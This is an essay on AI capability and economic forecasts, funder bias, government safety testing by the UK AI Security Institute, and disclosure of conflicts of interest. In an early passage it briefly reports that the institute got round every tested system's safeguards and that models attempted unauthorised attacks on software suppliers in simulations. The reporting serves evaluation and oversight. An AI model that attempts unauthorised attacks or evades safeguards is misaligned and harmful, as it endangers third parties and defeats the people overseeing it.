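AISI runs its own tests, but the companies decide which models it can test early and how. The Trends Report explains that the companies give AISI access to checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, sometimes before public release. They often don't let AISI retrain a model for a particular task, as a determined attacker might. AISI says it may therefore underestimate what models can do.

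The timing of access can also change the result. AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and only a later one completed both simulated attacks. AISI had no legal power to demand the later checkpoint. If Anthropic had not supplied it, the May update would have described a noticeably weaker model.

AISI works closely with companies. It has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. Some of its staff used to work for these companies, but its agenda and announcements don't mention secondments, in which a company lends the government staff it still employs.

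AISI's published findings suggest that it hasn't gone easy on its partners, though an institute in this position could be tempted to. It has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a similar attack during AISI's own incident. The Trends Report is harder to judge this way because AISI didn't name the companies or models in its charts.

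Anyone can test models with downloadable weights without permission, so these models give a rough idea of how much AISI would lose if companies stopped cooperating. AISI found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the length of the longest tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, an institute that could test only downloadable models would underestimate that length by a factor of roughly two to three. That is a serious error, but the institute would still see the trend, several months late. It could also pay to use closed models after their release.

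The EU has a similar problem despite its stronger laws. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic about Mythos and request access to it. IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* explains that from August the EU's AI Office could check whether advanced models deployed in the EU had adequate safeguards. That power may not help much with a model that a company chooses not to offer in Europe.

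### American tests and an international report

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. IAPP reports that an executive order on AI innovation and security allows the US government to evaluate models before companies deploy them. CAISI's joint work with AISI consists of tests, not forecasts. In 2024, they tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

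In July 2026 an American agency and its British partner assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its hacking ability trailed that of the leading closed American models. The American agency has an obvious interest in that finding, so the British partner's involvement makes it more credible. AISI's results for two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, suggest a similar gap.

Funding is harder to trace in official assessments that summarise other people's work. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2026* synthesises existing research. Its secretariat is drawn from AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and Bengio chairs the series. The British state owns the copyright, but readers can't tell from that who funded the studies the report summarises. To judge a forecast in a synthesis like this, a reader has to check who funded the original paper.

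Official documents also cite one another. The Government Office for Science cites the international report for the claim that AI outperforms PhD-level experts on some open-ended science questions. AISI, whose own tests had produced the same finding, helped run the international report and worked on the Office's scenarios. Officials who read all three sources might think they had three independent confirmations, although AISI contributed to each.

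### Five scenarios instead of one forecast

The Commission defended von der Leyen by recommending preparation for different scenarios. The British government published five scenarios on 15 June 2026, and Aldane reported on them in July. The Government Office for Science wrote them with AISI and the technology department to update a set from 2023.

For the original set, the Office began with five important and very uncertain questions, such as how capable AI would become and how well countries would cooperate. It gave each question two extreme answers, which makes 32 possible combinations. Its analysts removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. More than 70 experts took part. In 2026 the Office rewrote the evidence and made job losses a separate sixth question, because AI could be widely used without replacing many workers.

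| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Safeguards contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Safeguards fail to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Systems are mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Relatively strong, but many people lose their jobs |
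| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems with goals their makers didn't intend pose severe risks |

Open Frontier is especially useful because in it AI progress slows but the danger remains. Models that already exist could do a lot of damage if they spread widely and nobody secured them, so ministers have a reason not to relax even if a forecaster moves AGI back by ten years.

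The Office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so officials can't assume Take-Off has a one-in-five chance. They can still make decisions by comparing the regret from each possible mistake. In an invented example, a cyber defence programme costs £1 billion and would prevent £5 billion of damage in Open Frontier and Take-Off, but none in the other three scenarios. If the government builds it and one of those three happens, it has wasted £1 billion. If it doesn't build it and Open Frontier or Take-Off happens, it is £4 billion worse off than it could have been. A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret should build the programme.

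That rule gives an unlikely scenario as much influence as a likely one, which could lead to very expensive precautions. A rough probability helps. In this example, the programme pays for itself on average if the two dangerous futures together have more than a 20% chance, and ministers may be able to agree on whether they do without agreeing on a date for AGI. Without any probabilities, each department may also plan for whichever future suits its existing policy.

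The scenarios reduce the government's dependence on any one forecaster, but the Office still had to draw on outside evidence. It used METR's figures to show that the length of software tasks AI could complete with about a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase in 23 months means the length doubled about every three months, faster than any trend in the table of doubling times. Comparing two individual models can exaggerate progress if the first was unusually weak or the second unusually strong.

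The Office warned that the measure covers specific tasks and doesn't imply the same ability in other work. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* includes a similar caution beside its own time-horizon chart.

The Office relied on an Anthropic press release for one of its most serious claims. It wrote that AI had crossed critical thresholds in 2025 and that systems had "been found to 'substantially increase the risk of severe misuse'". The claim may well be true. Anthropic's critics would call such a statement "doom marketing", though a company that admits its product could be dangerous might seem to be speaking against its own interest. The Office could have avoided that argument by citing the virus study that AISI, already a partner in the project, had published six months earlier.

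## Are sponsor-funded forecasts too optimistic?

Sponsor-funded forecasts of AI's economic impact are probably too optimistic on average. Most of them are for 2030 or later and can't yet be checked, so the best evidence comes from medicine and toll roads. Capability forecasts have a more mixed record. Company executives have made predictions that came true late or not at all, while independent forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

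### How to recognise bias

A forecast can be high without being biased, since AI may turn out to be worth a great deal. Bias is easier to see when people with different funders answer the same question. If consultants working for AI companies consistently forecast larger gains from AI than government economists do for the same country and year, the difference is probably not due to chance. The funding still might not be the cause, because a company may mainly fund research where it already expects good news.

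Once the outcomes are known, researchers can also check whether the errors are mostly in one direction. An unbiased forecaster should be too high about as often as too low. But a single surprise can make many forecasts wrong in the same direction. The pandemic made nearly every economic growth forecast for 2020 too high, whoever paid for it. A fair check therefore needs forecasts of many separate events, and there have been only a few in AI so far.

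### Drug trials and cost-effectiveness studies

Medicine has the most evidence on how results differ by funder. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covers 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the company-funded ones would.

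The reviewers looked for the cause in common flaws, such as failing to report unwelcome results, and found no difference between the two groups of studies. Company-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got the treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Some of the slant may therefore enter when someone writes the summary, much as Google's qualifier "under the right conditions" disappeared from later versions of the £400 billion claim.

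Sponsors have more room to influence an AI forecast than a drug trial, because patients' actual outcomes limit what a trial's researchers can report. However, Cochrane's figure of 1.27 can't show how much to reduce the £400 billion figure, because it measures how often results were favourable, and the reviewers couldn't combine the papers that measured how large the effects were.

Cost-effectiveness studies are a closer match to AI impact forecasts because both use models full of assumptions about the future. These studies estimate what a treatment costs for each extra year of healthy life it provides. Xie and Zhou (2022) examined 8,192 of them in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, published in the BMJ. After adjusting for differences between the studies, they found that industry-funded studies had about twice the odds of reporting a cost below $50,000 per healthy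 year, a common threshold for good value. Among studies of treatments that cost more and worked better than the alternative, industry-funded estimates of the cost per healthy year were 33% lower.

This is probably the best available evidence of how sponsorship affects a model. It doesn't isolate the effect of sponsorship, because companies may be more likely to pay for studies of their better products. Drug companies also submit these models to health agencies, whose staff may examine them closely before agreeing to pay for a drug. No agency had to approve the £400 billion figure before ministers used it, so there was less pressure to make it accurate.

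### Toll roads

Toll-road forecasts are useful evidence because they can easily be checked against actual traffic. Harvey (2019), a literature review for the Australian government's transport research bureau, cites a study of 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels. On average, traffic in the first year was 77% of the forecast. Traffic on toll-free roads was much closer to the forecast, at 96%.

Lemp and Kockelman (2009), in *Understanding and Accommodating Risk and Uncertainty in Toll Road Projects*, report that traffic forecasts for toll roads and toll-free roads had similarly wide errors, but the toll-road forecasts tended to be too high. Uncertainty alone would not produce that bias. Raising money for a toll road usually requires a revenue forecast, which may encourage optimism, though it is also easy to overestimate drivers' willingness to pay.

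The most useful comparison comes from a 2002 study of 32 toll roads by the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's, which Lemp and Kockelman review. It separated forecasts commissioned by banks from those commissioned by other clients. A bank loses money if a road it financed attracts too few drivers, so it has good reason to want an accurate forecast. Public agencies, bidders and interest groups may want the road built, and a high forecast helps them win approval. The table gives first-year traffic as a share of the forecast.

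| Risk of the project | Banks' forecasts | Other clients' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| High | 0.7 | 0.45 |

The banks' forecasts were too high, so some of the optimism did not come from clients who wanted the road. But the other clients' forecasts were worse at every level of risk, and the gap was widest where the future was hardest to predict. The 32 roads were split into six groups, so each average covers only about five roads. Standard & Poor's kept the details of its risk index secret, so outsiders can't check the grouping.

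Forecasting the effects of AI looks more like forecasting traffic on a high-risk toll road than on a low-risk one. In countries with no history of tolls, traffic on toll roads reached only 58% of the forecast, compared with 81% in countries used to tolls. When Public First made its estimate for Google in 2023, no country had experience of businesses adopting generative AI on a large scale.

Some of the error was in timing. After about eight years, traffic on the high-risk roads reached about 90% of the banks' forecasts and 80% of the other clients'. This supports the argument that the £400 billion figure is only a few years early. In a later sample of 25 roads, however, traffic barely caught up, rising from 77% of the forecast in the first year to 79% in the fifth.

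Selection also tends to make forecasts for the roads that get built too optimistic, even when every forecaster is honest. If ten consultants each assess a different road, investors will tend to build the ones with the highest forecasts, which are the most likely to be overestimates. No one plans an economy around a single AI forecast, but newspapers and ministers have a similar reason to repeat the highest forecast they can find.

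By a rough calculation, a sponsorship bias as large as those in medicine and toll roads would explain only about half of the gap between £400 billion and the British government's central estimate of about £120 billion. A cost that is a third too low makes each pound of spending look 1.5 times as productive. On high-risk toll roads, the other clients' forecasts were inflated about 1.6 times as much as the banks'. Dividing £400 billion by either number gives £260–270 billion, still more than double the government's estimate. Honest differences in assumptions could explain the rest of the gap.

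### Impact forecasts in one unit

The table below compares AI forecasts by funder in a common unit, percentage points of extra growth a year in output per worker, or in GDP where the forecaster gave only that. For British totals in pounds, the conversion divides the gain by the GDP the government expects in the target year, then spreads the result over the years in between. Public First's own conversion of the Google figure was higher, at 2.6% a year.

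Microsoft's *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows* gives the result of Public First's later model. Ingham's *EY lifts UK growth forecast to 1.6 per cent on AI investment* (2026) reports that the consultancy EY expects AI to add £50 billion by 2030. If EY means a single year's gain, that is less than even the British government's slow scenario.

Goldman Sachs's 2023 figure is as reported in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) supplies three academic estimates: Acemoglu's, one by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and one from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton budget model. The first two are for total factor productivity, so the table multiplies them by 1.75, as BCG does.

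The newest forecast is for the British Chambers of Commerce (BCC), a business group. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), an independent research body, modelled it using two scenarios from Anthropic. *UK must not let other countries pull ahead in use of AI* (Hughes, 2026) reports NIESR's finding that AI could raise GDP by more than 10% by the end of 2031.

| Forecast | Who paid for it or made it | Extra growth, points a year |
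|---|---|---|
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Academic economists | 0.9–2.3 |
| Public First, UK, 2023 | Google | 1.9 |
| NIESR, UK, 2026 | BCC, using Anthropic's scenarios | 1.9 or more |
| Public First, UK, to 2035 | Microsoft | 1.6 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Goldman Sachs, an investment bank | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, US, revised 2026 | Anthropic | 0.7–1.2 |
| OECD, UK, 2025 | Member governments | 0.4–1.3 |
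| BCG, UK, 2026 | BCG, which helps companies adopt AI | 0.3–0.8 |
| EY, UK, 2026 | EY, which also advises companies on AI | 0.4 |
| Wharton budget model, US, 2025 | University of Pennsylvania | 0.15 |
| Acemoglu, US, 2024 | Academic economist | 0.1 |

The midpoints of the forecasts from companies and business groups average about 1.3 points a year, compared with about 0.7 for those from academics and the OECD. A sceptic would expect this gap, but its size depends heavily on which forecasts are included. Leaving out Aghion and Bunel would cut the second average to about 0.4, and adding another optimistic academic forecast would raise it.

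The forecasts also differ in country, date and method. Both 2023 forecasts are high, and they were made during the first excitement over ChatGPT. Some later company forecasts are much lower. Funding might explain the difference between Google's figure and the OECD's, but so might the two years between them or the way each team estimated adoption.

The widest gap in the table is between academic estimates, the highest of which is nearly 20 times the lowest. Acemoglu used a task-based method similar to Aghion and Bunel's, and none of the three was writing a report for an AI company. They disagree mainly about how many tasks firms could profitably hand to AI. A sponsor can therefore get a high forecast without anyone cheating, by hiring a consultant who sincerely holds the more optimistic of these two respectable views.

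BCG earns money from AI projects, so its place near the bottom is evidence against the simplest theory of bias, that firms forecast larger gains when they profit from AI. BCG says its figures are lower because it counted only what AI can do now. For sectors where it lacked good evidence, it also assumed a 15% gain for workers using AI, half the figure the OECD used throughout.

BCG has more to gain from the difference between its scenarios than from the total. It expects 0.3 points a year if firms only use off-the-shelf tools, and 0.7 or 0.8 if the most suitable industries also adopt custom tools and redesign their work around them. Management consultants like BCG sell help with that redesign. BCG could be right about the benefit, but a minister checking for bias should look most closely at the extra 0.4 or 0.5 points.

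### What Anthropic did with its own estimate

Anthropic's first estimate for the United States was 1.8 points a year, which it placed towards the upper end of recent estimates. It warned that it might have overestimated the time savings behind the figure, because people also spend time on a task outside their conversation with Claude.

The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports the task success rates that led Anthropic to cut its productivity estimate by about half. When businesses used Claude through their own software, it succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Anthropic could have withheld this data if it had wanted only a high estimate, so the revision counts in its favour.

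The BCC's use of Anthropic's scenarios is more worrying. Korinek and colleagues wrote the scenarios for the Anthropic Institute. In their scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change, American GDP is 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. They wrote, "The scenarios are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". They also left catastrophic risks out of the model.

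NIESR used a moderate scenario, in which 4% of tasks become 35% more productive, and a substantial one, in which 12% of tasks become 57% more productive. Multiplying the two percentages in each scenario gives 1.4% and 6.8%. The BCC's 10% almost certainly comes from the substantial scenario, with extra investment and another year of growth making up the difference. The 10% depends on AI spreading that far, and nobody has estimated how likely that is.

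Shevaun Haviland, the BCC's director general, nevertheless used the figure to argue for policy. In remarks prepared for a summit on 8 December 2026, Haviland accepted that the prime minister was right to tackle the security risks of AI, but called falling behind in adoption "an equally significant economic risk". As in the safety-rule example, an impact forecast became an assumption about risk, with the benefit put at 10% of GDP and no figure given for damage.

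Haviland also promised "better jobs", but in Anthropic's version of the substantial scenario, AI mostly replaces workers instead of assisting them, and American unemployment rises modestly to 4.6%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The BCC, not Anthropic, chose how to present the result, and it didn't use the most extreme scenario available. Even so, an AI company's conditional calculation became an argument for government incentives within about three months.

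### Asking everyone the same question

Karger and colleagues came closest to a fair test of whether people in the AI industry expect more from AI than others do. They put identical questions about the American economy to economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

Economists, AI experts and superforecasters all gave a median forecast of 2.5% annual GDP growth for the five years to 2030, and the public gave 2.4%. The economists and AI experts also agreed on total factor productivity growth of 1.2% a year. Their forecasts differed only over the longer term, with AI experts expecting GDP growth of 3.0% by 2050 and economists 2.5%. When asked to assume very rapid AI progress, the AI experts expected 5.3% and the economists 3.5%.

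These results suggest that people who build AI don't privately expect an economic boom by 2030. If company forecasts for that year are too high, the cause is more likely to be what companies choose to commission and publish than what their engineers believe. The evidence is limited because the final sample includes only 27 company employees, the published medians combine them with 25 policy researchers, and about 97% of the invited experts didn't complete the survey. An engineer also has much less to gain from an optimistic survey answer than a company has from an optimistic report.

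The way people are asked affects their forecasts at least as much as who they are. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults how soon AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would help. Their model, using the median answers, put GDP in 2030 about 8% higher than without AI, or roughly 2 points of extra growth a year. The public in the Karger survey, asked directly about growth, expected almost no change from today's rate. One likely reason is that people who answer separate questions about AI don't account for everything that might slow the economy.

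### The economic record so far

Forecasts for 2030 can't be scored yet, but some early evidence is available. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5% a year.

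That is well below the forecasts for Google and Microsoft, though it needn't contradict them. Forecasters who assume that adoption follows an S-curve expect little effect in the early years, and AI was improving quickly during the survey. The executives were optimistic too, though most of them don't sell AI. People can expect a technology to start paying off soon without a sponsor's encouragement, even after three years in which it hasn't.

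BCG found no clear link in Britain between productivity growth and the use of AI. National growth figures could also mislead anyone trying to score these forecasts. According to Ingham, EY raised its forecast for British growth in 2026 from 0.9% to 1.6% because of AI investment. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody who uses it becomes more productive. A government that wants to check the £400 billion figure should therefore look at output per hour in the firms that use AI, and consider construction growth separately.

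### The record of capability forecasts

Independent forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted AI's scores on several tests. They expected the best system to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. It solved 50%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

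The Forecasting Research Institute got a similar result from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's 2026 panel was also too cautious about time horizons, and Epoch AI's report for Google DeepMind underestimated progress in mathematics. So a forecast funded by an AI company made the same kind of error as forecasts without such funding.

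Executives' forecasts have more often been too fast. In March 2024 Elon Musk, whose company xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year, but it wasn't. A year later Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By the deadline that was roughly true of some teams at Anthropic, but not of the software industry. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers, so Amodei was wrong mainly about how quickly the practice would spread from one company to others.

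Executives have also been right. Von der Leyen's prediction for 2026, which drew on the optimism of Amodei and others, held up better than her critics expected. People also remember famous executives' bold predictions much better than their dull ones, so a list of failures is not a fair sample of their predictions.

*AI 2027* provides a fairer test because it contains many dated predictions. When the AI Futures Project graded the ones for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group was grading its own work, but the result is easier to believe because it was unflattering. The forecast overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 even though no company selling AI is known to have paid for it.

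The AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027 in November 2026. Sentinel, another forecasting group, also brought its date for superhuman AI forward that month, from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). Both groups now think their earlier dates were too late, but only events can show whether they were.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the best AI systems scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. Developers knew what the test looked like and could work towards it, so AI's ability to solve unfamiliar problems in general probably improved less than these scores did.

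### Better tests, slower work

Experts have overestimated how much AI would help people with real work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's best-known experiment. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

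The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economics experts predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. After finishing, the programmers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The economists had no more reason than anyone else to overrate AI, yet their forecasts were the furthest off, so sponsorship probably did not cause their error. The experiment was also small, and it covered experts working on familiar code, where AI helps least.

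METR's later work, with newer tools, found that AI sped programmers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2 instead of slowing them down. METR thought this estimate was too low because some programmers kept tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI out of the experiment. A forecast that was badly wrong in early 2025 may therefore have become roughly right within a year or two, as AI improved.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its immediate usefulness. A government that lowered every AI forecast to correct for optimism would underestimate the danger, since a hacker can use a new ability on the day a model comes out, while raising every forecast because test scores beat predictions would lead it to expect economic benefits too early.

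### Why might a sponsor's forecast be higher?

Selective publication is the hardest explanation to check because outsiders can't see unreleased forecasts. A company could commission several forecasts and release only the one it likes, which would make the public record one-sided even if every consultant were honest. Anthropic's revision shows that low forecasts are sometimes published, but not how many are withheld.

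There is more direct evidence that sponsor-funded forecasts are based on optimistic scenarios. Google's figure applied "under the right conditions", and Public First, in its report for Microsoft, called £550 billion a plausible central estimate "with the right enablers in place". BCG describes its results as what Britain could gain if firms adopt AI as fast as they adopted the internet. All three are estimates of a good outcome, so a minister who reads one as the expected outcome could be misled even if its assumptions are all correct.

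The sponsor also has a reason to choose that kind of question. If the gain depends on skills, data centres or regulation, the forecast supports whatever the sponsor wants the government to do about them. Microsoft's announcement listed planning, power and permitting among the things holding Britain back. The year before, the company had committed £2.5 billion to AI skills, security and data centres there.

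Forecasts that share a method could all be wrong in the same way, and comparing them by funder would not reveal the error. BCG counts every hour that AI saves as an hour of extra output, and says that the OECD and Goldman Sachs do the same. If workers used only half of the saved time productively, all three forecasts would be about twice as high as they should be. Their agreement would still look like confirmation, because they come from a consultancy, an organisation of governments and a bank.

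Finally, sponsors might know more than other forecasters. Early access to unreleased models could explain why some executives foresaw progress that superforecasters thought very unlikely. Inside knowledge is a much weaker explanation for forecasts of AI's impact. Google may know what its next model can do, but it has no special knowledge of how soon a dental practice or a building firm will reorganise its work around AI. If inside knowledge explained high growth forecasts, the AI company staff in the Karger survey should have expected faster growth by 2030 than the economists did, but the combined results give no sign of this.

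## Who discloses the funding, and where does the disclosure get lost?

Readers can't allow for a sponsor's interest unless they know who the sponsor is. Forecasters have a duty to name whoever paid for their work. A government that cites the forecast should pass that name on, and an adviser who uses it to recommend policy should declare any personal stake. Public First named Google as its funder, but officials later repeated the figure without the name. Other forecasters have been slower to name their funders, and in Brussels an adviser's interests have led to a formal complaint.

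### Naming the funder and keeping the name

Public First named Google as the client in both the foreword and the introduction of its 2023 report, and added that Google had not supplied extra data or endorsed any of the estimates. The executive summary gives the £400 billion figure without mentioning that Google commissioned the report. But it also lists Google's policy requests, so hardly anyone who opened the report could have missed that it was Google's.

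Public First was more open about its polling than about its £400 billion forecast, which nobody could recalculate. It offered readers the full tables from its polls of over 4,000 people and 1,000 business leaders, so they could check, for example, that 65% of the people using Google's free business listings thought the listings brought in customers.

After that, the funder's name reached later readers only if each citation repeated it. Clifford's footnote credited Public First, Skills England cited Clifford's plan instead of the study, and a later release cited nothing. A name can easily get lost this way without anyone hiding it. If each writer copies from the one before, and two out of three include the funder's name, there is about a 30% chance that the name will still be there after three citations. New Zealand's strategy attributed its figure to industry research and put Microsoft's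 name in brackets beside it. Anyone who copied that sentence would probably copy the name too, but they would be less likely to copy a footnote.

### FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, but the public didn't learn this until after the launch. Under its contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on 20 December. Until then, FrontierMath appeared to have no ties to the companies it would rank. OpenAI then announced that o3 had scored just over 25%, when models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

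Epoch disclosed the funding at that point, but didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. That came out after a contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that, according to the post, they knew nothing of OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their work. The contractor thought people should know, before they agree to write problems, whether their work might help a company improve its AI.

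Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more systematically. The contract, which Epoch had agreed to, explains why the public didn't know about OpenAI's funding, but Epoch was responsible for not informing many of its contributors.

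OpenAI's access to the solutions is more important to disclose than its funding. A developer with that access could train a model on the solutions, perhaps by accident, which would make the model's score much less meaningful. There is no evidence here that OpenAI did this, but readers would not have known to check for it if the disclosure had been only "funded by OpenAI".

The same is true of a commissioned forecast. A sponsor might choose the scenario, see drafts or block publication. Public First's note covers what data Google supplied, but not whether Google had any of these powers.

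Epoch AI promised that in future it would tell contributors and the public about sponsorship and data access from the start. Epoch's *Our Funding* now lists OpenAI's payment for the original FrontierMath benchmark and for two further jobs in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. The page gives amounts for nearly all donations but none for paid work, and it may leave out contracts under $30,000, so outsiders can't tell how much of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI.

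### Authors with company jobs

In 2024, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pointed out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the 17 had ties to for-profit companies, and that the article didn't mention those ties. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded companies that new rules might affect, including Databricks and World Labs.

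In October 2024 the authors added a notice to the article that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the views were their own, but they still named no people or companies. Such a vague notice can be unfair to the other authors, because readers may suspect all 17 of having a stake.

The jobs were no secret, and many AI researchers would already have known about them. But the article was for policymakers, who might not have. Casper and colleagues argue that a policymaker who knew about these ties might have read the article very differently. They disagree with its position, which gave them a reason to look for faults in it. But anyone can check the affiliations.

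This case relates more directly to danger than Google's forecast does. A government that accepted the article's standard of evidence would probably wait longer before regulating AI. The standard might still be right, since company employees can make good arguments about evidence.

### Research that a company doesn't publish

Disclosing a study's funder doesn't help if the study is never published. In 2025 the magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Four anonymous sources told the magazine that this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious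 research and being OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. It said its economists still produced rigorous analysis, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. The memo fits either account, because a company could write it to discourage bad news or to get more useful research.

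The articles about this all rely on WIRED's four sources, so they amount to one report. Cunningham's message is the strongest part of it, but it is a complaint about tension, and a specific study that OpenAI refused to release would be stronger evidence. Cunningham's work at METR now includes time horizons, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

If the allegation is true, OpenAI could put its name on every study it publishes and still mislead governments. Each study might be accurate, but officials would see too few of the ones with bad news.

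### Advisers' interests

Clifford, who wrote the UK's Action Plan, co-founded Entrepreneur First, which backs people starting technology companies, including AI companies. This was public knowledge and presumably one reason Kyle asked him to write the plan, since people who know the AI industry well often have money in it.

Clifford's interests also differ from Google's. Google benefits if British firms buy more AI, whoever builds it. An investor in British start-ups could gain more from the plan's recommendation to build British competitors at the frontier of AI, even if the £400 billion never arrived. Readers would need to know about both interests to judge the plan, but even a complete footnote about Google would leave out Clifford's.

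A similar appointment caused an open dispute in the EU. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe its special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe will advise von der Leyen on subjects including data centres and chips, and write a report with recommendations. He has also chaired the supervisory board of the engineering company Siemens since 2018, according to Eunews (2026).

The European Commission said it had checked for conflicts of interest before the appointment and found none. Its announcement, *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, named only the two roles that Snabe would suspend and left out Siemens. A week later, four campaign groups wrote to the Commission asking it to revoke the appointment (The Good Lobby, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy*, 2026). The table lists their objections.

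| Organisation | Snabe's tie | The groups' concern | Step the Commission announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Chairs the supervisory board | It lobbied to exclude AI in certain sectors from the EU's AI Act | None |
| C3.ai, an AI software company | Board member, with shares worth over $4 million | He still owns the shares | Suspends board role |
| Google Cloud | Advisory board member | The recent role could still influence him | Suspends role |
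| Bloom Energy | Board member and investor | It supplies power equipment for data centres | None |
| Temasek, an investment fund | Board member | It owns stakes in companies such as Nvidia and Amazon | None |

*Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament also raised concerns. A Commission spokesperson promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards", but also suggested that Snabe's impartiality was not at risk because the Commission had approved his appointment. That reasoning is circular, since the critics were questioning the approval. The Commission also said it had safeguards for when Snabe returns to industry (*European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place*, Agence Europe, 2026).

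The Commission's better argument was that nobody on its staff had Snabe's breadth of experience. That is plausible, given how much trouble governments have had hiring AI experts. The Commission also pointed out that the role is unpaid, but this does little to answer the critics, who were worried about what he could earn elsewhere. Suspending a board seat also doesn't change the value of his shares.

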